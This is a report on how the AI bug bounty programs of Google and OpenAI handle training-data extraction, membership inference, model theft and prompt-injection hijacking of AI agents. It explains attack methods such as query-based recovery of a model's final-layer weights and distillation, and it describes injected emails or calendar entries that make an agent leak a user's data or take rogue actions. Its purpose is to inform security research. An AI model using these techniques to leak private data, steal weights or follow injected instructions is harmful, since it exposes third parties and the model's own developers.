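# AI Vulnerability Reward Programs and Their Coverage of Training-Data Extraction and Model Theft

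## How bug bounties work, and what it means to extract data or steal a model

A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws that meet its rules. Software companies have long used these programs to find security holes before criminals do, and the large AI companies now run them too. AI products have the ordinary flaws of web software, such as a page that shows one customer another customer's files, but they also have flaws that come from the model itself, the trained network that produces the answers. Users can sometimes get a model to recite passages from its training data. They can work out hidden parts of the model from its answers, or use the answers to train a copy. They can also get it to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, which researchers call a jailbreak. Companies pay for some of these findings and reject others, and the rules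 differ among Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Mozilla's 0DIN, which buys reports of flaws in other companies' models.

Many AI companies don't pay researchers for reporting flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 40% ran a bug bounty program. Another 16% ran a vulnerability disclosure program, which gives researchers a channel and rules for reporting flaws but doesn't pay them. Twenty-one vendors gave little more than a contact address, and 36% had no public channel at all. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

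### What a policy contains

What happens to a report about extracted data or a stolen model depends mostly on four parts of the program's policy: scope, reward, permission to test and disclosure terms.

Scope is the set of products and kinds of flaw that the company accepts. A finding can be in scope, out of scope or not mentioned. A company may still act on a flaw that its policy doesn't mention, so a researcher has to guess how it will treat a report of one. Piao and colleagues note that the policy for the code editor Cursor doesn't mention AI flaws, yet its makers patched one that let an attacker run code by planting instructions for the editor's AI agent.

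The reward section usually sets payments by severity. Of the programs that Piao and colleagues studied, 33 published their rewards for AI flaws, and 20 of those used the same reward table for AI flaws as for other flaws. Of the other 13, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

A company running a bug bounty gives permission to test by stating which systems and methods researchers may use. It often adds a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow those rules. Two thirds of the policies that mention AI have a safe harbor clause, compared with 18% of the rest. Permission matters more than usual for the attacks below because some of them take millions of automated queries, which a company's ordinary terms of use may forbid.

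Disclosure terms set whether and when a researcher may publish a flaw. Under the usual arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay, often 90 days. Only 56% of the policies that mention AI have a section on disclosure.

### From submission to payment

Suppose a researcher finds that an odd prompt makes a chatbot print a stranger's name, home address and phone number. She reports the prompt, the output and the harm she thinks could follow, using the company's own form or a platform that handles reports for many companies.

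The report goes first to triage, a quick check by analysts. At the platform Intigriti, the triage team tries to reproduce the flaw and checks whether it fits the program's scope. The team then forwards the report or closes it as a duplicate, out of scope, not applicable, spam or informative. If the analysts need more detail to reproduce the flaw, they can send the report back; HackerOne's *Report States* has a "needs more info" status for this. After confirming the flaw, the HackerOne analyst suggests a severity, using the standard CVSS scoring formula, and an award from the program's price table.

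The company then checks the report itself. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a handbook page, tells the software company's security staff to verify the platform's work and decide whether the report is out of scope, duplicates another or describes an intended feature. A valid report goes to the engineers, and the researcher may get to test the fix before the company marks the case resolved. A report closed as invalid can lower the researcher's reputation score on HackerOne.

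Some vendors reroute reports instead of accepting or rejecting them. OpenAI, for instance, runs separate bounties for security and safety and may move a submission from one to the other. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors that direct AI issues to a separate form or email address and offer no reward there.

### Getting data out of a model

How the report about the stranger's address is handled depends on where the address came from, which may be the training data. A language model learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, until it predicts its training text well. In the process it can store whole passages, which is called memorization. Training-data extraction means recovering those passages by querying the model. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, treats memorization as a fact about the model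 and extraction as a fact about its outputs. A model can therefore memorize text that nobody ever extracts. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) showed early on that simple queries can recover some memorized text, including sequences that occur only a few times in the training data.

A chatbot can print a passage from its training data without having memorized it. For example, if a user types the first sentence of a famous novel and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot can copy the sentence from the prompt. Short phrases are also easy to guess. Cooper writes that the usual minimum for claiming extraction is a match of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 37 words of English.

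Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much shorter matches can overstate memorization. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, which is public, and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after the model's training ended. They gave the model the opening of each passage and let it continue. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, which it couldn't have memorized. Good guessing therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, the rate on training passages fell to 0.74%, and the only match among the new passages turned out to be older text.

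Their definition of extractable memorization therefore requires that the model be more likely to produce the passage than comparable unseen text, and that an attacker be able to extract it within a realistic number of queries. Far more text can meet the first condition than the second. By their measure, the open model Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 queries per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of it word for word.

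Membership inference is a narrower attack that tests whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or enough of it to test, and need not recover any text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The method is weak against language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) reports that one of the strongest known attacks scored below 0.7 in practical settings, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

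People confuse membership inference with extraction partly because attackers combine them. An attacker can have the model generate a lot of text, then use membership inference to pick out the parts that came from the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested this procedure with several inference methods. Even Google's 2023 bounty criteria gave membership inference as another name for training-data extraction.

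Model inversion produces a likeness of the training data. Suppose a face-recognition model has learned to identify a hundred employees. An attacker gradually adjusts an image until the model identifies it as one particular employee with high confidence. The result may look like her, but it need not match any photograph in the training set. NIST likewise says that inversion reconstructs something typical of a class and can't directly recover the training examples.

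The stranger's address could also have leaked from somebody's account or the current session rather than from the model's weights. Chatbots work with a lot of text that was never in their training data, including uploaded files, the developer's hidden instructions and the contents of a connected mailbox. NIST describes an attack in which an outsider plants instructions where an email assistant will read them, and the assistant forwards the user's private messages to the attacker. Tighter permissions might stop that leak, but replacing the model's training data would not. A researcher can often identify the source by trying the same prompt from a fresh account, with no files attached and web search switched off. If the address still appears, it probably came from the weights, unless the model made it up.

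Programs often cover only leaks from an account or session, which resemble the breaches security teams have always handled. In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, unauthorized access to data came up nine times and was in scope every time. Data leakage, which they group with flaws in the model itself, came up six times and was out of scope in two of them.

### Three ways to steal a model

Model theft can mean copying the weight files, recovering some weights through queries, or training an imitation.

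Weight exfiltration means copying the model's files. The thief gets in through a security flaw or with an insider's help, and leaves with the complete working model. The flaw to report is a badly configured server or a stolen password, both familiar to bounty programs, and the fact that the files contain a model affects only how severe the flaw is.

The other two routes need only ordinary queries and are together called model stealing. (NIST and many company policies call it model extraction, which is easy to confuse with extraction of training data.) In distillation, the thief sends a model many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The imitation may have a different design and share no weights with the original. Any single query could have come from a paying customer, so a company can recognize distillation only by the volume, pattern or purpose of the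 queries.

Two groups worked out the linear algebra for recovering actual weights through queries at about the same time: Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. To choose the next token after a prompt $p$, a language model first computes a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden vector $g(p)$. It then multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ with $h$ columns and one row for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary. The product $z = W g(p)$ is a list of $l$ scores, which the model converts into probabilities. The model's width, $h$, is much smaller than $l$. The first Llama models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Every list of scores is a combination of the same $h$ columns of $W$, so all the lists lie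 in a space of only $h$ dimensions, whatever the prompts. If $h$ were 1 and $l$ were 3, every output would fall on a single line through three-dimensional space. An attacker who collects more than $h$ lists of scores as the columns of a matrix $Q$ can find the width by counting how many of those columns are independent.

Rounding errors distort the count, so the attacker computes the singular values of $Q$, which measure how far the outputs spread in each direction, and looks for the point where they suddenly drop. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, Carlini and colleagues got 2,047, one less than the true width. Commercial interfaces don't provide complete lists of scores, but in early 2024 some showed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise any token's score. An attacker could reconstruct the whole list by raising a few tokens at a time into the visible range.

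The same calculation also yields $WG$, the matrix $W$ multiplied by an unknown invertible $h \times h$ matrix $G$. No number of further queries will reveal $G$. For any invertible matrix $S$, replacing $W$ with $WS^{-1}$ and changing the earlier layers to produce $S g(p)$ instead of $g(p)$ leaves the scores the same for every prompt, because $WS^{-1}S g(p) = W g(p)$. The two models have different weights but identical outputs, so nobody can tell from outside which one the company owns. Most models have normalization layers, and for those the argument works only when $S$ is a rotation or reflection, which still leaves infinitely many candidates.

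This makes a phrase like "exact weights" ambiguous, and Google's 2023 criteria used almost that phrase to define what was in scope. An attack of this kind can never qualify under a strict reading, since it always recovers $WG$, but it does qualify under a looser one, because $G$ amounts to a choice of coordinates. When Carlini and colleagues used the true weights to solve for $G$, their recovered matrices matched the real ones almost perfectly. It is also unclear whether recovering the model's width would qualify. The attack can find this number exactly, but it is only one part of the architecture. The attack reaches only the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it further.

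### Why these findings fit bounties badly

A triage analyst expects to reproduce a flaw by following the steps in a report. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce the memorized passage on only some tries. If the passage appears with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tries is $1 - (1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1%, ten tries give less than a 10% chance of seeing the passage, and a 95% chance takes about 300 tries. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) includes the number of tries in its definition of extraction for this reason. A careful report would give a success rate, the number of queries and a comparison with text the model can't have seen, but few bounty forms ask for these. Five of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied cited poor reproducibility as a reason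 for excluding AI issues.

The researcher often can't complete the proof alone either. Companies rarely publish their training data, so an outsider who has extracted a passage may have no way to check it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) raises the possibility that earlier attacks had recovered far more than anyone could verify. Stolen weights are also hard to check from outside. Carlini and colleagues knew they had computed the correct widths for OpenAI's models because OpenAI confirmed them. The analyst handling such a report would have to ask whichever team holds the data or the weights.

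A company can close an ordinary security hole by changing some code, but a memorized passage is spread through the model's weights. Filtering the output blocks that passage but not the others the model has memorized. Retraining is expensive, and NIST warns that attackers can recover information that developers have tried to make a model unlearn. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that its method still worked on some of the affected companies' systems after the customary 90-day disclosure period.

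Weight recovery is easier to block. The attack fails without the setting that raises or lowers a token's score, but customers also use that setting to keep unwanted words out of the output. Finlayson and colleagues saw no obvious fix that would preserve both the model's design and the interface's usefulness. They preferred to call the leak a feature, because outsiders can use it to detect unannounced changes to a model. That is a minority view of what counts as a vulnerability, but a defensible one, and GitLab's staff may reject a report on the grounds that it describes a feature.

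These findings also fall between security and model behavior. NIST classifies training-data extraction and model extraction under privacy, alongside leaks of user data, and jailbreaks under misuse, but in practice the categories overlap. Cooper notes that models trained to act as chatbots tend not to recite their training data when researchers use the standard methods, so attackers use jailbreaks or further training. An analyst who receives a report containing both a jailbreak and somebody's personal data has to decide which of the two it is about. Jailbreaks were in scope in only three of the 11 mentions that Piao and colleagues counted, so the researcher who found the stranger's address would do well to begin her report with the address.

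## Google: from the 2023 criteria to the AI Vulnerability Reward Program

Google has run bug bounties since 2010, but it first published detailed criteria for AI products on October 26, 2023. Under those criteria, the researcher who found the stranger's address could have earned a reward only if the address was sensitive and not already public. Google (2023) presented the criteria as part of the voluntary AI commitments that it and other companies had made at the White House that July.

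### The October 2023 criteria

Most of the categories came from Google's red team, a group of employees who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) had listed six common attacks on AI systems. The bounty criteria combined two of these into one category: backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) and data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data). Google marked particular scenarios in each category as in or out of scope.

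| Category | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Hidden instructions that change a victim's account or assets, or that feed into decisions affecting victims; extraction of a product's initial prompt, if it contains sensitive information | Jailbreaks, false answers and other bad content in the researcher's own session |
| Training-data extraction | Reconstruction of training items that leaks sensitive, non-public information | Reconstruction of non-sensitive or public information |
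| Manipulating models | Backdoors and poisoned training data, if the model's output changes a victim's account or data | None listed |
| Adversarial perturbation | Inputs that reliably fool a security control in a way an attacker can exploit | Wrong outputs with no convincing route to harm |
| Model theft | Extraction of the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Imprecise extraction, or extraction from a non-confidential model |
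| Anything else | Bugs that clearly meet the program's usual standard for security or abuse | Harm already possible with other tools; issues Google already knew about; output that appears to be under copyright |

Most of the in-scope scenarios involve a victim other than the person typing. For example, the program covers an attack in which instructions hidden in an email make an AI assistant delete the recipient's files, but not a user getting a chatbot to write something offensive in his own window. Extraction and model theft don't fit this pattern, because an attacker can carry out either one alone from his own account. Google therefore needed other tests for them, and it used whether the data was secret and how exact the copy was.

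The secrecy test excluded a great deal, because large language models learn mostly from text on the public web and most of what they memorize is public. If the stranger's address came from an old web page, it was sensitive but public, and on the plain reading it was out of scope. Google didn't define "non-public," so it's unclear whether the term covered a page that its owner had since deleted or a stolen database that somebody had posted online. Private material that should never have been in the training data, such as customers' emails, would clearly have qualified. But outsiders couldn't see the training data, so a researcher couldn't know beforehand whether it contained any.

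The testing rules made this harder still. As of March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* required researchers to target only their own accounts and never attempt to access anyone else's data. Yet an extraction attack qualified only if it revealed sensitive information, which would usually belong to somebody else. Google presumably didn't intend its testing rules to exclude a finding it had listed as in scope, but it wrote no exception for extraction, which a cautious researcher would have wanted.

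Google defined training-data extraction as the verbatim reconstruction of sensitive training examples, then added that it was "also called membership inference." In the rare-disease study described earlier, showing that a patient's record was in the training data reveals the diagnosis. A researcher who showed this would have a valid report under the name "membership inference" but not under Google's definition, because she wouldn't have reconstructed any text. The analysts would probably have rejected her report, since both scenarios Google listed under the heading also involve reconstruction, even though the harm to the patient could be greater than the harm from a leaked phone number.

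The confusion could also lead someone who had recovered a passage to think that Google wanted a statistical test of membership as well as the text. Google would hardly need one, since it could search its own training data for the passage. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still listed the two attacks as one in March 2025, 17 months after the original post.

Google's criteria covered model theft only when an attack extracted the "exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model. A distilled imitation was therefore out of scope, however well it performed, and it was unclear whether the partial weight recovery by Carlini and colleagues qualified. A researcher who worked out the full architecture could qualify without recovering any weights.

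A report of a model reciting a published novel was out of scope both because the text is public and because Google excluded potential copyright issues. An unpublished manuscript is harder to classify because it could be private, sensitive and copyrighted. The criteria had no order of priority, so an analyst could have justified either accepting or rejecting a report about one.

### The old reward grid

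Until October 2025, Google handled these reports under its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program. Google considers an abuse risk to be a feature that someone can misuse to cause unexpected damage. One of its examples is changing a business's rating on Google Maps with a flood of fake reviews. Google can't sensibly remove reviews from Maps, so it looks for safeguards that make large-scale misuse difficult. Memorization poses a similar problem because a model stores a private email through the same process it uses to learn everything else.

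Google set the reward by rating the probability and the impact of an attack:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| **Medium probability** | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| **Low probability** | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Hall of fame credit only |

Impact depended on the potential for privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, and on how many users were at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID or access to the victim's device, and on how likely the victim was to notice. The panel decided the final amount and could pay more for an unusually clever or severe finding.

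An extraction attack could score well on probability because the attacker needs nothing from the victim, and a person whose details were in the training data can't tell when a chatbot outputs them. But the attacker usually can't choose whose details come out, which makes the attack less useful against any particular person. Impact would depend on what was extracted. One address might count as low impact and earn $1,337 if the probability was high, while a method that reliably produced thousands of private records could earn the highest reward.

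Model theft fitted the grid less well, because the main victim of copied weights is Google, and Google defined impact in terms of harm to users. A panel could still have counted the harm that criminals might do with the copy, or used its discretion, since Google had described its models as sensitive intellectual property and their protection as a high priority.

### The program of October 2025

Google announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program on October 6, 2025. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote that it would combine the rules and rewards for AI flaws, and that AI issues from the abuse program had moved there. Google security engineering managers Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett acknowledged that the scope of AI rewards under the old arrangement "wasn't always clear," according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

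The program has eight categories. Google labels two of them S, for security, and six of them A, for abuse. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* between them describe all eight:

- **Rogue actions:** changing a victim's account or data, with a clear effect on security.
- **Sensitive data exfiltration:** leaking sensitive information without the user's approval.
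- **Phishing enablement:** placing lasting HTML code on a Google-branded site, where other users see it without a warning that it isn't Google's, if the result would make a convincing phishing attack.
- **Model theft:** taking a model's complete, confidential parameters.
- **Context manipulation:** making lasting changes to a victim's AI environment without much action on the victim's part.
- **Access control bypass:** getting data out of resources that should be closed to the attacker.
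- **Unauthorized product use:** switching on server-side features without permission.
- **Denial of service:** persistently blocking a victim's use of a product.

Press accounts seem to disagree about prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model. SecurityWeek lists it with jailbreaks among the exclusions, while heise online lists hidden injections among the qualifying bugs. Both can be right if Google pays for what an injection achieves rather than for the injection itself. A prompt that makes Gemini ignore its instructions earns nothing by itself. In heise online's example of a qualifying attack, someone plants a calendar entry that gets the AI to open the victim's smart shutters and switch the lights on or off.

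Rewards depend on the product as well as the category. The flagship tier covers AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier covers AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the secondary Workspace applications, and a third tier, called "other," covers most other AI features. Rogue actions earn up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. Sensitive data exfiltration earns up to $15,000 in the flagship and standard tiers and $10,000 in the third. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) reports a base reward of at most $5,000 for model theft.

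Google then multiplies the base reward according to the report's quality and novelty, which can raise the top reward from $20,000 to $30,000. At the same factor of 1.5, an outstanding report of model theft would earn $7,500, a little over half of the old grid's maximum.

### What counts as model theft now

The new wording removes most of the doubt about whether partial copies qualify. A single layer isn't a complete set of parameters, so the attack by Carlini and colleagues wouldn't qualify even if it recovered that layer exactly. The new wording also drops architecture, which removes any argument that recovering a model's width might be enough. A distilled copy still doesn't qualify, because it has its own parameters.

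That leaves weight exfiltration, and Briefly's example for the category is an exposed Google API rather than an attack that queries the model. This fits awkwardly with the program's definition of an AI issue. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, interaction with a language model or another generative system must be an integral part of the flaw. No published attack recovers all the parameters of a large commercial model by querying it, and a thief can copy the files from a badly protected server without interacting with the model. If Google applied the two rules strictly, almost nothing would qualify for the category. An attack that tricked an AI agent with access to the weight files into sending them out would satisfy both. Google probably doesn't apply the definition that strictly, since it chose to list model theft by name.

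An ordinary permissions flaw in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running models, shows how such a theft can work in practice. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, manipulated the jobs that the platform runs to tune a customer's model. This gave them access to far more resources than they should have had and made it possible to steal models. They reported the problem privately, and Google fixed it.

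Someone who finds a flaw like this may earn more under Google's cloud program. Arghire (2026), in *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*, reported in November 2026 that Google would pay up to $250,000 for architectural flaws that give an attacker full administrative control. The maximum is 50 times the $5,000 base reward for model theft. Only the most serious cloud flaws would earn it, but a flaw that exposed Google's most valuable weights could well be one of them. The $5,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much Google would pay to prevent theft of its models.

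No other Google program obviously covers distillation. In a report on threats in late 2025, Google called distillation attacks "model extraction" and described them as a growing method of stealing intellectual property. According to TechInformed, the company considers them a breach of its terms that may lead to takedowns or legal action, and it uses real-time defenses meant to make the imitating model worse. Keeping distillation itself out of a bounty is reasonable, because anyone who can buy answers from a model can train on them, and Google would learn nothing from a report that this is possible. But Google could fix a flaw that let someone get around the real-time defenses, and none of the eight categories describes such a flaw.

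### Where training-data extraction went

Google no longer lists training-data extraction separately. None of the eight categories mentions training data, and the earlier distinction between public and non-public information is gone. It is unclear from the published categories whether extraction now counts as sensitive data exfiltration or is no longer covered by the program.

There are good reasons to think that training-data extraction still counts. A model that prints a private email from its training data has leaked sensitive information without anyone's approval. Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that AI issues from the abuse program had moved to the new one, and announced no exception for extraction. The list of categories is also open-ended. Infosecurity Magazine describes the qualifying flaws as "including, but not limited to" those Google names, provided the report demonstrates a clear threat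 within the program's scope.

The evidence against this comes mainly from how Google uses the phrase elsewhere. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) named rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure as the key risks of AI agents, meaning systems that act on a user's behalf. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire for companies that use such agents, gives "data exfiltration" as another name for the second risk. The two risks became the bounty's two best-paid categories five months after the paper came out. They most naturally describe an agent that has access to someone's mailbox and leaks its contents. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster that Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo presented at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference in 2026, likewise gives sensitive data exfiltration and rogue actions as examples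 of the program's concerns. In both examples the cause is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI will read.

The phrase "without user approval" also suggests that the data belongs to a user of the product, who could have approved or refused its transfer. The stranger whose address appeared in the chatbot's output may never have used a Google product, and nobody would have asked for her approval.

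A report of extracted private training data probably still has a chance of a reward if the researcher files it as sensitive data exfiltration. She could earn up to $15,000 or nothing, depending on how the panel interprets that category. The old rules were strict, but it was clear that only private data qualified. Now she can't tell whether sensitive information from a public web page might also count, or whether Google would reject both that and private data.

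### Rule changes in 2026

Google changed several of its other bounty programs in 2026, largely because AI tools had made reports so easy to produce. In March it tightened the rules of its program for open-source software after a surge of AI-generated submissions. Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, while others identified real coding mistakes in places where they did little harm. On October 1 it stopped accepting reports of product flaws under that program. According to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026), Google called the vast majority of the automated submissions invalid and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

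The pause didn't extend to the AI program. Flaws in Google's open-source projects that are closely tied to its AI products go to that program instead, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google also cut rewards in its Chrome program, and researchers told SecurityWeek that some were now a tenth of their former size. None of these reports mentions a change to the AI program's categories or rewards. The October 2025 rules therefore appear to still be in force, though Google can revise them at any time and has revised other programs quickly.

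### Why jailbreaks go to the feedback button

Google asks people to report jailbreaks, false answers and copyright problems through each product's feedback function, and pays nothing for these reports. In a passage quoted by SecurityWeek, the company says it doesn't consider a bounty "the right format for addressing content-related issues." Its bounties are meant to attract reports of security flaws and abuse, and to reward them promptly. Kotsovinos and Flynn add two practical reasons: the feedback function records details that the safety teams need for a diagnosis, such as the model version and the user's context, and fixing these problems requires long-term safety training of the whole model.

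This argument is fairly convincing for jailbreaks. There are so many ways to phrase a forbidden request that blocking one achieves little. Google learns more from a large sample of failures than from a single report, and it would have to decide which of many similar prompts deserved a bounty. The open-source program received many poor reports, which suggests that offering anyone $500 for jailbreaking a chatbot might attract many too, although Google didn't give that reason in 2025.

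Memorized data is a harder case. The model version matters because one version may output a passage that the next does not, but a bounty form could also ask for the version. The feedback function records a single conversation, while good evidence of memorization can take hundreds of queries. A researcher might well run those with a script, in which case the most important evidence would be in her own records.

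Safety training is only a partial remedy, because the address remains in the weights and a jailbreak may extract it again. Google would also want to block the passage in the output, find out how it got into the training data, and remove it before training the next model. Each of these tasks has a clear end point and could go to a particular team, like the repair of a security flaw.

The strongest reason for separating memorized data from other content is that it can harm somebody outside the conversation. A jailbreak usually gives the user what he asked for, but a chatbot that prints a stranger's address exposes someone who asked for nothing and doesn't know it happened. Google drew this distinction in its 2023 criteria, which put private training data in scope and sent jailbreaks to the feedback channel. Its 2025 explanation gives no reason for abandoning the distinction. If analysts now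 treat recited personal data as a content issue, they are applying Google's argument about jailbreaks to a problem it doesn't fit.

Copyright also complicates reporting, because a single method of getting a model to recite its training data might produce novels, news articles and private emails. Under Google's rules, the novels belong in the feedback channel, while the emails may belong in the bounty program. But the same flaw is behind all of these results, and an engineer trying to fix it would want to see them together. A researcher can avoid splitting the findings by reporting the method itself and using the most sensitive private passage as the example.

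### What Google has paid

By October 2025 Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. The total covers about two years, starting with the 2023 criteria. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that all its bounty programs together paid over $17 million in 2025 alone, to more than 700 researchers.

According to the same review, Google paid over $400,000 for more than 70 reports at an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, or roughly $5,700 per report. Google doesn't say whether its two-year total for AI reports includes this event. If it does, Google paid only about $30,000 for all other AI reports over the same period, which is no more than the new program's maximum for a single flaw. If it doesn't, the real total was nearly twice the published one. Either way, the event accounted for a large share of the money,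 so the total is a poor guide to what an uninvited researcher could expect to earn.

Neither the announcement nor the review breaks down the AI payments by type of flaw, so they don't show whether Google paid for training-data extraction or model theft.

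## OpenAI: a security bounty, a safety bounty and what falls between them

OpenAI opened its bug bounty on April 11, 2023, six months before Google published its AI criteria. It has since raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 and added a second program for safety and abuse. Neither program's announcement lists a category for training data. OpenAI's rules on model theft are also vague, but in some ways broader than Google's.

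### The 2023 exclusion

The first program covered security flaws in ChatGPT, in the API (which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models) and in OpenAI's accounts with outside services. OpenAI (2023) offered $200 for a minor flaw and up to $20,000 for an exceptional one. Bugcrowd, a platform similar to HackerOne, handles the reports.

The rules on Bugcrowd excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless a problem had "an additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service" (quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*).

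A private address in a chatbot's answer is arguably a breach of confidentiality, which is a security impact in the ordinary sense, but the breach consists entirely of the content of the response. To qualify, the researcher who found the stranger's address would apparently have needed to show an "additional" impact. If the model had output a working password to one of OpenAI's servers, for example, the danger to the server would have been separate from the text. The researcher would have had to report the password without using it, because the program also excluded attacks that relied on stolen or leaked credentials.

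OpenAI said it excluded model safety issues because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." Addressing them often takes substantial research, so it asked people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. Melissa Bischoping, a research director at the security company Tanium, defended the limits in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). She said that a limited scope often helps a company follow up on every report, and that a company may well be working on a problem that its bounty excludes.

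OpenAI's argument works for most jailbreaks, for the same reasons that Google's does. But it depends on how OpenAI could fix a problem, while the rule depended on whether the problem appeared in the model's output, and these two tests can classify the same finding differently. The weight-recovery attack by Carlini and colleagues uses only the model's responses, yet OpenAI could block it with a discrete fix, restricting one API setting. Memorization falls in between, since a filter is only a partial fix. OpenAI also evidently found the excluded reports useful, since it collected them through the form. The argument is a better reason for sending such reports to a different team than for paying nothing for them.

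### Higher rewards and a research grant

On March 26, 2025, OpenAI raised the top reward to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings." The announcement, *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), mentions training data, but in connection with research grants. "Unintended exposure of private training data" was one of the problems applicants could propose to work on.

A grant is little use to someone who has already found a leak, because OpenAI chooses which proposals to fund before the work begins. By that time, OpenAI had funded 28 projects after reviewing more than a thousand applications. Still, the grant shows that OpenAI took the problem seriously and saw it as a research problem, which is consistent with its argument in 2023.

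The latest increase came in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT, the API and the coding agent Codex can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional ones can still earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses that depend partly on report quality and a five-tier loyalty scheme. On average, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled. OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports it hadn't yet paid for, and promised to make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days.

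Most researchers earn far less than these sums. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that in late March 2026 the program's Bugcrowd page showed 417 rewarded flaws and an average reward of $590.95 over the previous three months.

### The Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI launched a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers agentic risks, proprietary information, and account and platform integrity (OpenAI, 2026).

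The main agentic risk is that an attacker's text hijacks a victim's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The category also covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and other agent behavior that could plausibly cause material harm. Researchers may test connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to other software, if they obey the terms of the companies whose software they connect to.

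A hijack must work at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't give a number of attempts, and luck can decide the result of a short test. In ten attempts, an attack that works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, while one that works 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of falling short. The threshold keeps analysts from investigating attacks that worked only by luck, but it also excludes attacks that do a lot of harm at a low success rate. For example, a malicious email that reaches 10,000 people and hijacks 5% of their agents takes over 500 of them.

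The account and platform integrity category covers bypassing OpenAI's controls on automated use, manipulating the signals it uses to decide which accounts to trust, and evading a suspension or ban. If a flaw gives users access to data or features beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants it reported to the security program instead.

The safety bounty's maximum reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a researcher must report a severe problem that she can reproduce consistently and recommend clear steps for dealing with it. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that the problem must be in the design or implementation of an active product and must let an attacker cause material harm. Any victim account must be the researcher's own test account. OpenAI won't pay for "general product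 improvements."

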